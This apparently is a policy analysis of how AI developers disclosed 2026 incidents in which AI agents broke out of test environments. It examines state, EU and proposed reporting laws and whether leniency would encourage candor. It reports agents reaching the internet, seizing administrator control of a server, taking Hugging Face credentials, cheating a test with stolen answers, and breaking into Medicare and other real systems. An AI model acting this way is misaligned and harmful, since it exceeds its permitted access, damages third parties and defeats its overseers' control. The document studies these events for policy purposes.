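On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

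The length of the delay depends on the starting point. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, counts from the attack. Counted from the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took one day. But its staff had seen warning signs much earlier:

- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
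- On 27 June a security alert led responders to agents doing much the same thing in a hacking test. The staff on call decided that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents got out again the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. The public learned of the incident eight weeks after the first signal.

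OpenAI published its account in stages. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), its first statement left out so much that executives at other AI companies publicly asked for more. OpenAI released an update on 29 July, gave a conference talk on 5 August, and published the full technical report on 26 August. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They therefore did not examine the warnings from May and June, and the public has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled those warnings.

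OpenAI may not have had to report any of this. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the breach arguably fell outside the state laws on AI incidents.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July as the reason for the review. Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July, told the testing contractor and the three affected organizations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

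A misunderstanding with the contractor had left the test machines connected to the internet, and models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems. The earliest incidents were in April. Anthropic got in touch with two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In its account, Anthropic does not mention reporting the incidents to a government agency.

Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,006 test runs, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026). The agents missed a set of transcripts, the logs of what a model did in each run. Anthropic's staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it led them to a fourth incident, from January, which the company disclosed on 9 September. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity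 Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before.

Rules that reward prompt reports have the same problem. If Anthropic had spent August searching before saying anything, its first report would have been more complete, but three organizations would have gone longer without knowing that someone had broken into their systems.

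Anthropic then hired METR for an initial eight weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes the terms as broad. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

On 8 October Anthropic also told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic published a report on several incidents the next day but did not name the systems involved. The August applications came after its public account of the first three incidents, so Anthropic had not fixed the underlying problem by then.

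### Incidents that reporters found first

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public. According to Muncaster, OpenAI defended its decision by saying that there is no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

In September, after a press report, Google likewise confirmed what had happened in a test in May. Meta had made a statement on 5 August.

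On 17 September, soon after the Reuters story, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the first under its new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 6 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Ten days later, OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical and did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

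The published cases are a small part of the total. By early October OpenAI had privately informed more than 100 organizations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and obtained non-public figures. OpenAI says the agent reached no personal health records. The company learned of the access in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face breach. It notified the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

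The government heard 84 days after the event. OpenAI had known for somewhere between 10 and 40 of those days.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to notify people even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* quotes a second reason, that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and written to technical contacts instead of ministers. Neither explanation involves weighing a penalty against the chance of getting caught, but a company would be unlikely to admit that to a parliamentary committee.

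The promised change had already had some effect. OpenAI told the state government of New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new real-time monitoring of its training runs. OpenAI is also searching its records back to November 2025, which Information Age says costs more than $500,000 a day. Few smaller developers could afford a self-audit on that scale.

### The cases side by side

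| Incident | From the event to telling those affected | What brought it to light | Duty to report | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 days | The victim's announcement and OpenAI's own alert | Doubtful under state law | Letter from 15 states, Senate inquiry, California lawsuit |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Own search after OpenAI's disclosure | Doubtful for similar reasons | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demand, METR investigation |
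| Fourth case (Anthropic) | 6 to 8 months | Own search while preparing files for METR | Doubtful for similar reasons | As above |
| German wiki and other sites (OpenAI) | – | Reuters report | OpenAI said there was no clear standard | OpenAI's disclosure framework followed |
| Test in May (Google) | Public after about 4 months | Press report | – | – |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 12 weeks | Own search after the Hugging Face breach | Australia had no mandatory scheme for AI incidents | Parliamentary hearing, government taskforce |
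| Visa forms (Anthropic) | 4 to 5 months for the first | Anthropic's report to the State Department | The White House called reporting mandatory a day later | White House directive |

The Australian government is still considering whether the Medicare breach broke existing law and whether to make reporting compulsory. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome a mandatory scheme.

### How likely was anyone to find out?

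When an AI agent breaks into a system, the detection probability p depends on how likely someone is to notice the intrusion and then trace it to the developer.

There is evidence about whether four of the affected organizations noticed the intrusions themselves. Hugging Face did, but the two organizations that Anthropic reached did not, and Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Suppose, based on these cases, that victims notice one intrusion in four and can trace half of those. An enforcer that relied on victims would then hear of one incident in eight.

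Even that is probably too high. Intrusions that victims don't notice are the most likely to be missing from the count, because they usually become public only if the developer admits to them.

Hugging Face is the exception on the second step too. It had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence and had gone to law enforcement, so it might have identified the attacker itself. OpenAI did not know on 17 July that it was at risk of exposure, but by 20 July exposure was likely whatever it did. OpenAI also had a practical reason to disclose, because only Hugging Face could cancel the credentials that the agents had taken.

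The developers themselves were slow to find out what their models had done.

| | Time until the developer knew | Time from knowing to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's earliest of the first three | 3 to 4 months | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | 6 to 10 weeks | 10 to 40 days |

Unlike Kaplow and Shavell's offenders, these companies did not know what they had to report for most of the delay, and the evidence was in logs that nobody had read. Leniency for reporting would have shortened that part of the delay only if it had led the developers to search sooner. Arlen and Kraakman's concern about companies that avoid looking therefore fits these cases better than the idea of directors hiding a known crime.

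The chance of detection has risen since July. Reporters are looking for more cases, the authorities have demanded records, and METR can question Anthropic's staff. A developer that found an old incident in its logs in October had much less reason to expect it to stay hidden than one that found the same incident in June.

### Did one disclosure prompt the others?

Searches began soon after OpenAI's disclosure and turned up old incidents, as would be expected if the disclosure had led other developers to search. Anthropic began its search within two days and has explained why. OpenAI's own review, which found the Medicare breach, also grew out of the Hugging Face case. The incidents date from January, April, May and June, but none became public before mid-July.

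More capable agents may have caused more incidents, which would explain a rise in new cases over the summer. But that can't explain why Anthropic announced incidents from January and April only after OpenAI had disclosed its own.

Outsiders forced only some of the disclosures. Reuters exposed the wiki case, a press report preceded Google's confirmation, and Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI understood its own role in it. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have been close to exposing its first four incidents, and the Australian government had not noticed the Medicare breach.

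Pressure from regulators seems to explain the later disclosures better than the first ones. Anthropic started its search before 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August. OpenAI published its six incidents in September, after that letter and news coverage of its agents. Its framework could be a response to the letter, the coverage or Anthropic's actions.

Anthropic may also have expected less bad publicity from disclosing second, because it could compare its incidents with OpenAI's. Anthropic wrote that it had found its incidents itself, that its models had used an open connection where OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw, and that its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real. If this was part of Anthropic's reasoning, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's both by reducing the bad publicity it expected and by reminding it to check its logs. The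 timing can't show whether both effects were present, because either one would have led to a search soon after 21 July.

The first developer to disclose an incident received no reward, unlike the first cartel member to confess, and drew the most attention. Later developers therefore had little reason to disclose quickly, except the risk that their incidents would be exposed anyway.

The evidence for a chain of disclosures comes mainly from two companies. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* warned at the time that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases add to the number of incidents but provide little evidence about the developers that said nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer searched and found nothing, found something and kept quiet, or never looked. Even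 a developer that searches in good faith can be wrong about its own record, as Anthropic was for several weeks.

### What disclosure has cost so far

OpenAI received the first official response within two weeks. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told the company to keep everything related to the breach. Senator Josh Hawley and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, each opened an inquiry in September, and Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month.

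On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over attacks by its AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) describes the claims as public nuisance and unfair competition, and no court has tested them. Bonta's office says that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. In the complaint, Bonta criticizes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as mostly public material, blog posts and redacted letters. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, paid for an independent one and notified the affected organizations, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had found.

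A company deciding whether to disclose would notice that OpenAI's admissions now support the state's case, and that its published reports have not satisfied the state's demand for records. Arnold and Llerena predicted in July that companies that volunteered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent legal demands for documents to both companies on 14 October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission had opened its investigation during the summer. Anthropic received its demand on the same day as OpenAI, even though it had told victims within three days. However, the letter from the 15 states and the California suit targeted only OpenAI. That may reflect the harm its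 agents did, the number of incidents, or its slow and partial disclosure. Two companies are too few to tell which mattered most.

Anthropic's disclosure to the State Department prompted a mandate for all AI companies. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up five days earlier, declared that they must disclose and repair security incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the mandate in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for ignoring it.

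Its legal force is unclear. On 17 October Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due around February 2027.

None of these developers was promised a discount for disclosing, so a developer that reported could expect the same penalty as one that was caught. Under the reporting condition, reporting then never pays if the publicity cost is also the same either way. It can pay if exposure by someone else brings a higher publicity cost than a confession. Suppose the penalty is $20 million, and the publicity cost is $50 million for a confession and $200 million for exposure. Reporting then costs $70 million, while silence has an expected cost of $220 million multiplied by p, the probability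 of exposure, so reporting pays if p is above about 32%.

The Australian case suggests that those two publicity costs do differ. Much of the criticism there was about how late OpenAI sent its email, though it had at least sent one. Kwon would have faced harsher criticism in Sydney if a journalist had found the breach first. But nobody has put a dollar figure on either cost, and the companies may have had reasons to disclose that the formula leaves out, such as a sense of obligation to the organizations their models had harmed or pressure from employees.

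The FTC's next step could also affect how openly developers investigate themselves. The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* reports that the commission plans to seek testimony from researchers at METR, which both companies brought in to examine their incidents. Preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to find its fourth case. If outside reviewers become witnesses, a developer's lawyers will have a reason to keep the next review as narrow as the one OpenAI commissioned, or to advise against one.

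## What AI reporting laws require and whether they reward candor

OpenAI had a point when it defended its silence about the wiki incident by saying there was no clear standard for reporting. The European Union has reporting rules, and three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents. But the state laws cover few events, and only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California and Illinois punish developers that don't report and offer nothing to those that report early. New York appears to do the same.

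### What the states count as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident, which means one of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
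2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behavior don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

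New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

### The Hugging Face breach under the definition

Nobody was injured at Hugging Face and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth event could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each of its elements.

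OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test using stolen answers, which could count as deceiving their developer. But they may have just used every available means of solving the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

**Outside a test designed to elicit it.** The breach began in a test of hacking skills in a closed environment. OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, so this element is arguably met.

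Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. More capable agents do increase the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI, and a breach with limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties.

SB 53 also supports the opposite reading of the last element. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The incident only has to demonstrate increased risk, so the absence of serious harm doesn't settle the question. On this view, deception may be harder to prove than increased risk. OpenAI reported in August that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server, which subverts a control but doesn't require deceiving anyone.

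Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53. When he sued OpenAI in November, he reportedly claimed public nuisance and unfair competition rather than a violation of SB 53. That fits Arnold and Llerena's doubts, but he may also have thought an SB 53 claim, capped at $1 million per violation, wasn't worth the effort.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that a developer does not have to report anything until it knows whether a model was deceptive and how much risk that implies, even though a report should help answer those questions.

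### Deadlines, penalties and confidentiality

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
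| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Discount for early reporting | None | None apparent | None |

The Illinois column comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the act's start date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's 24-hour rule. The New York penalties are less certain. They come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which says the financial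 regulator imposes them, whereas IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, says the attorney general enforces the act.

The starting point of the deadline matters as much as its length. OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken over the internal server. If the takeover had qualified as a reportable incident, California's deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack began. Illinois's wording also makes it harder for a developer to argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its lawyers finished classifying it.

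California and Illinois require every frontier developer to report, but only "large" ones, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, face the penalty. The report can be short. In both states it covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. A developer that learns more can amend its report, and neither state penalizes a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. These rules make it safer for a developer to report before it knows all the facts.

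Both states exempt reports from public records laws, which reduces the publicity a developer risks by reporting, but the authorities can pass the reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Both states will also publish annual summaries without developers' names. Since only a few companies train such large models, readers may be able to guess which one had the incident.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with its published safety framework, which has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The auditor could therefore find an incident that the developer never reported, which raises the probability of detection.

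### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the reporter monthly and inform directors quarterly.

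Illinois's act has nearly the same protections but lacks California's special burden of proof and provision for legal fees. Because of a drafting error, the clause that keeps employees' reports out of public records refers to the wrong section of the act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as something California's law had and New York's bill lacked, and it is unclear whether the final RAISE Act added it.

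Other California employees are protected if they report a suspected violation of the law, as Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff. But an engineer outside the safety team who knows about a dangerous event that broke no law could have no protection for reporting it. If Arnold and Llerena are right about the Hugging Face breach, an engineer who reported it only as a missed critical safety incident might have had to show that their belief was reasonable.

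Unlike the Justice Department's antitrust program, these provisions offer no reward. They make it less risky for an employee to come forward, but the employee may still have little to gain.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that train general-purpose models above a lower computing threshold, 10^25 operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Kodama and Chen list its deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the European AI Office:

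| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories must follow up at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause and the chain of events, which is much more than American states require.

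Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under Article 101 of the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In setting the amount, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and must also take into account commitments made under a code of practice. Article 101 does not mention self-reporting. Article 99, which covers fines that national authorities impose for other violations of the act, lists it as a factor, along with cooperation and efforts to limit harm. An AI developer could still ask the Commission for credit on grounds of proportionality, but has no guarantee of receiving it.

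Signing the code may also spare a company some requests for information, since the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that don't sign, such as Meta, may receive more of them. A company would get this benefit for committing to the code in advance, whether or not it ever reports an incident.

The EU rules might not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased.

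### What the laws leave out

| Event | State laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's bad medical advice kills a user | No report | Report within 10 days |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| An agent breaks into another company's servers, and nobody is hurt | Only if it deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Possibly within 5 days |
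| An agent tries to escape from a test, and staff stop it | Same condition | Probably no report |
| Tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Not an incident | Not an incident, but signatories must assess and manage the risk |

Most close calls therefore go unreported, although these are the events that NASA's aviation system was set up to collect.

Governments can also learn about dangerous capabilities from developers' risk assessments. Large developers in California and Illinois must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. A developer that finds a dangerous capability and neither releases nor uses the model may have nothing to submit.

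The word "any" also gives developers a reason to carry out fewer assessments, since they would then have less to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report an assessment's results encourages companies to skip the assessment unless the law sets minimum standards. In these two states, developers largely set their own standards in their published frameworks, though they can be fined for breaking them.

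Arnold and Llerena would require short reports on anything that is unexpected, shows advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or reveals a safety or security failure. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports, longer deadlines for less urgent events and, in some cases, anonymized data.

### Bills that would change the rules

The widest change would come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would remove the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the Hugging Face breach would probably qualify. Developers would have 72 hours to report confidentially to the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The largest developers would also have to give licensed outside assessors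 access to their records. The reporting provisions don't reduce penalties for reporting early.

As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. Trahan released an outline in November that would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

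The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but it might not have applied to that breach.

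Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A Utah legislator plans to reintroduce a bill that would require companies to report incidents and would protect employees who disclose problems. States may move faster than Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

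Two other initiatives do little to encourage candor. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to report and no penalty that an enforcer could reduce. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defense in injury lawsuits if an independent body had certified their models. This would have rewarded developers for passing an outside assessment, whether or not they reported what went wrong.

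### Why a duty changes the value of leniency

Reporting laws penalize companies that fail to report, while self-disclosure credit reduces the penalty for the misconduct a company reports. The Justice Department excludes mandatory reports from this credit, though summaries of its policy describe the exclusion differently. The duty to report and the credit conflict only if the exclusion covers reports owed to other agencies. In that case, a developer would earn no credit for reporting a crime that was also a critical safety incident.

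That would give developers a reason to interpret "critical safety incident" narrowly. California's report must explain why the incident qualifies, so a cautious developer that reports a borderline case would state in writing that it had a duty to report, and prosecutors could use this to deny it credit. California could also forward the report to federal authorities. If a developer told the state first and the Justice Department two weeks later, prosecutors might already know.

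Self-disclosure credit often has no penalty to reduce, because the state laws fine a developer for failing to report an incident, making misleading statements, or breaking its own framework, not for the incident itself. Reporting is still risky, because a description of what went wrong may show that the developer ignored its framework. The California and Illinois acts don't stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence, and Illinois developers must send it directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them. Pilots who report to NASA don't face this risk, except over crimes and accidents.

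If an incident broke no other rule, a developer that cares only about average cost will report it when the cost of publicity is less than the penalty for silence multiplied by the odds of detection, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of detection. The table sets p at one in eight, the earlier rough estimate of the share of intrusions that come to light, and at one in two for comparison.

| Maximum penalty for silence | Reporting pays if publicity costs less than (p = 1/8) | Reporting pays if publicity costs less than (p = 1/2) |
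|---|---|---|
| $1 million (a first violation under state law) | $0.14 million | $1 million |
| $3 million (a later violation in Illinois) | $0.43 million | $3 million |
| $365 million (FRONTIER Act, after a year of silence) | $52 million | $365 million |
| $600 million (EU, for a developer with $20 billion in turnover) | $86 million | $600 million |

The state penalties are too small to outweigh much bad publicity, and confidentiality could matter more. Suppose exposure by a journalist would cost a developer $200 million, while a confidential report would cost it $5 million, counting staff time and the risk of a leak. If the chance of exposure is one in eight, staying silent would cost $25.1 million on average, of which the $1 million fine accounts for only $125,000. The developer would do better to report, as long as it trusts the state to keep the report confidential and not to use it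 as evidence.

Leniency would be most useful for a developer that has already missed the deadline, because the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty encourages prompt reports but discourages late ones. Suppose staff failed to pass on an incident and the directors learn of it 100 days after the deadline. Reporting it then could cost up to $100 million. If the directors think there is a one-in-eight chance that the incident will come to light a year after the deadline, the expected penalty for staying silent is up to $45.6 million.

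A government could keep the duty to report and reduce the penalty for a developer that reports late but before anyone else exposes the incident. EPA already gives companies credit for some legally required reports, although it does not forgive a missed legal deadline. The RAISE Act lets the new office write its own rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so New York might be able to try this without a new law.

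## Whether promised leniency would change an AI developer's decision

Leniency applies to offenses, but an AI developer can learn things that a government badly needs to know without having committed one. If a developer's tests show that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has usually broken no law, so an enforcer has nothing to forgive. The effect of leniency therefore depends on what the developer has found.

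| What the developer finds | Example | Main costs of reporting it | What leniency can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of law | The developer ignored its published safety framework | Fines, lawsuits, bad publicity | The fine |
| A safety failure that broke no law | An agent got out of a test, and staff stopped it before it did any damage | Bad publicity, closer scrutiny | Only a penalty for reporting late |
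| A dangerous capability | A model turns out to be good at planning a biological attack | A delayed or blocked release, information for rivals | Only a penalty for reporting late |

A single event can fit every row of the table. The Hugging Face breach showed that the agents had unexpected hacking skill and had not been contained, and it is now part of California's lawsuit against OpenAI. A developer that has just found such an event in its logs may not know how to classify it. If leniency covers only breaches of law, the developer's lawyers have a reason to decide whether the event was one before anyone reports it.

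In a few cases, testing a model may itself be a crime. Someone who prompts a model to work out classified nuclear information could face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act, although it is unclear how the act applies to AI. Confirming that a model can design an illegal drug might mean making the drug. A promise not to prosecute would remove an obstacle to these tests, and the government would lose little deterrence because it wants developers to run them.

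*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) identifies legal liability as one of several obstacles to reporting. Developers also worry about exposing trade secrets, damaging their reputations, and taking these risks while their competitors stay silent. Leniency does not address those other three worries.

### Two calculations

Suppose a developer has failed to report an incident as California law requires. The fine F is at most $1 million. If the detection probability p is 0.5 and the publicity cost C is $10 million, the developer will come forward only if its penalty for reporting, R, is below

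0.5 × $1 million − 0.5 × $10 million = −$4.5 million

Even full immunity would not make reporting worthwhile for the developer, because it would save $0.5 million in fines on average, while reporting would cost an extra $5 million in bad publicity. A later violation in New York or Illinois can bring a $3 million fine, but even with immunity, reporting would leave the developer at least $3.5 million worse off on average. Under California's cap on fines, immunity would be enough only if the developer thought its chance of getting caught was above 91%.

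European fines can be far larger. The maximum of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in turnover. Even if p is only 0.1 and C is $100 million, the ceiling on R is

0.1 × $1.5 billion − 0.9 × $100 million = $60 million

Leniency can lead the developer to report here, but only if the discount exceeds 96%. A 75% discount, the most that the US Justice Department offers a company that narrowly misses a declination, would be enough only if p were above about 30%. The calculation also assumes that the developer expects the maximum fine. If it expects a fine below $900 million, it won't report even with full immunity.

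Daily penalties for silence could do more to encourage reporting than a discount on a small fine. A House bill described below would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day. The expected penalty would exceed the cost of publicity after five days of silence under the California example's publicity cost and detection probability, and after 450 days under the European example's.

### Who else might report it

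An enforcer can also raise p. Suppose, as in the earlier rough estimate, that a victim has a one-in-eight chance of noticing an intrusion and tracing it to the developer. Suppose also that an employee has a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, and an outside evaluator with access to the developer's records has a one-in-four chance of finding and reporting it. If these chances are independent, they combine as follows.

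| Who might expose the incident | p | Ceiling on R: $1.5 billion fine, $100 million publicity cost | Ceiling on R: $1 million fine, $10 million publicity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A victim | 12.5% | $100 million | −$8.6 million |
| A victim or an employee | 21% | $240 million | −$7.7 million |
| A victim, an employee or an evaluator | 41% | $555 million | −$5.5 million |

With the large fine, the evaluator alone more than doubles the penalty the enforcer can keep while still getting a report. The developer stays silent in every row with the small fine.

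A capability that the developer finds in its own tests has no victim. With these numbers, p is 10% if only an employee might reveal the capability and about 33% if an evaluator might too. Outside access therefore matters most for reports of such capabilities, which are also the reports that leniency affects least.

Several bills would provide some of this access. The FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let members of the public file confidential incident reports and give annual auditors access to a large developer's records, systems and staff. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which registered evaluators who find an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment didn't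 depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again may still hesitate to call a risk imminent.

### When the report could stop a release

When a developer reports a capability, the worst consequence for it may be the government's response. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a planned bill that would create emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

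Suppose the developer with $50 billion in turnover earns half of it from its best models. A three-week suspension would cost it about $1.4 billion. If the government would order such a suspension one time in ten after learning of the capability, whether from the developer or from someone else, the average cost would be $144 million. Adding this to the $100 million publicity cost lowers the ceiling on R from $60 million to about −$70 million, so full immunity from the European fine would no longer be enough to make reporting worthwhile.

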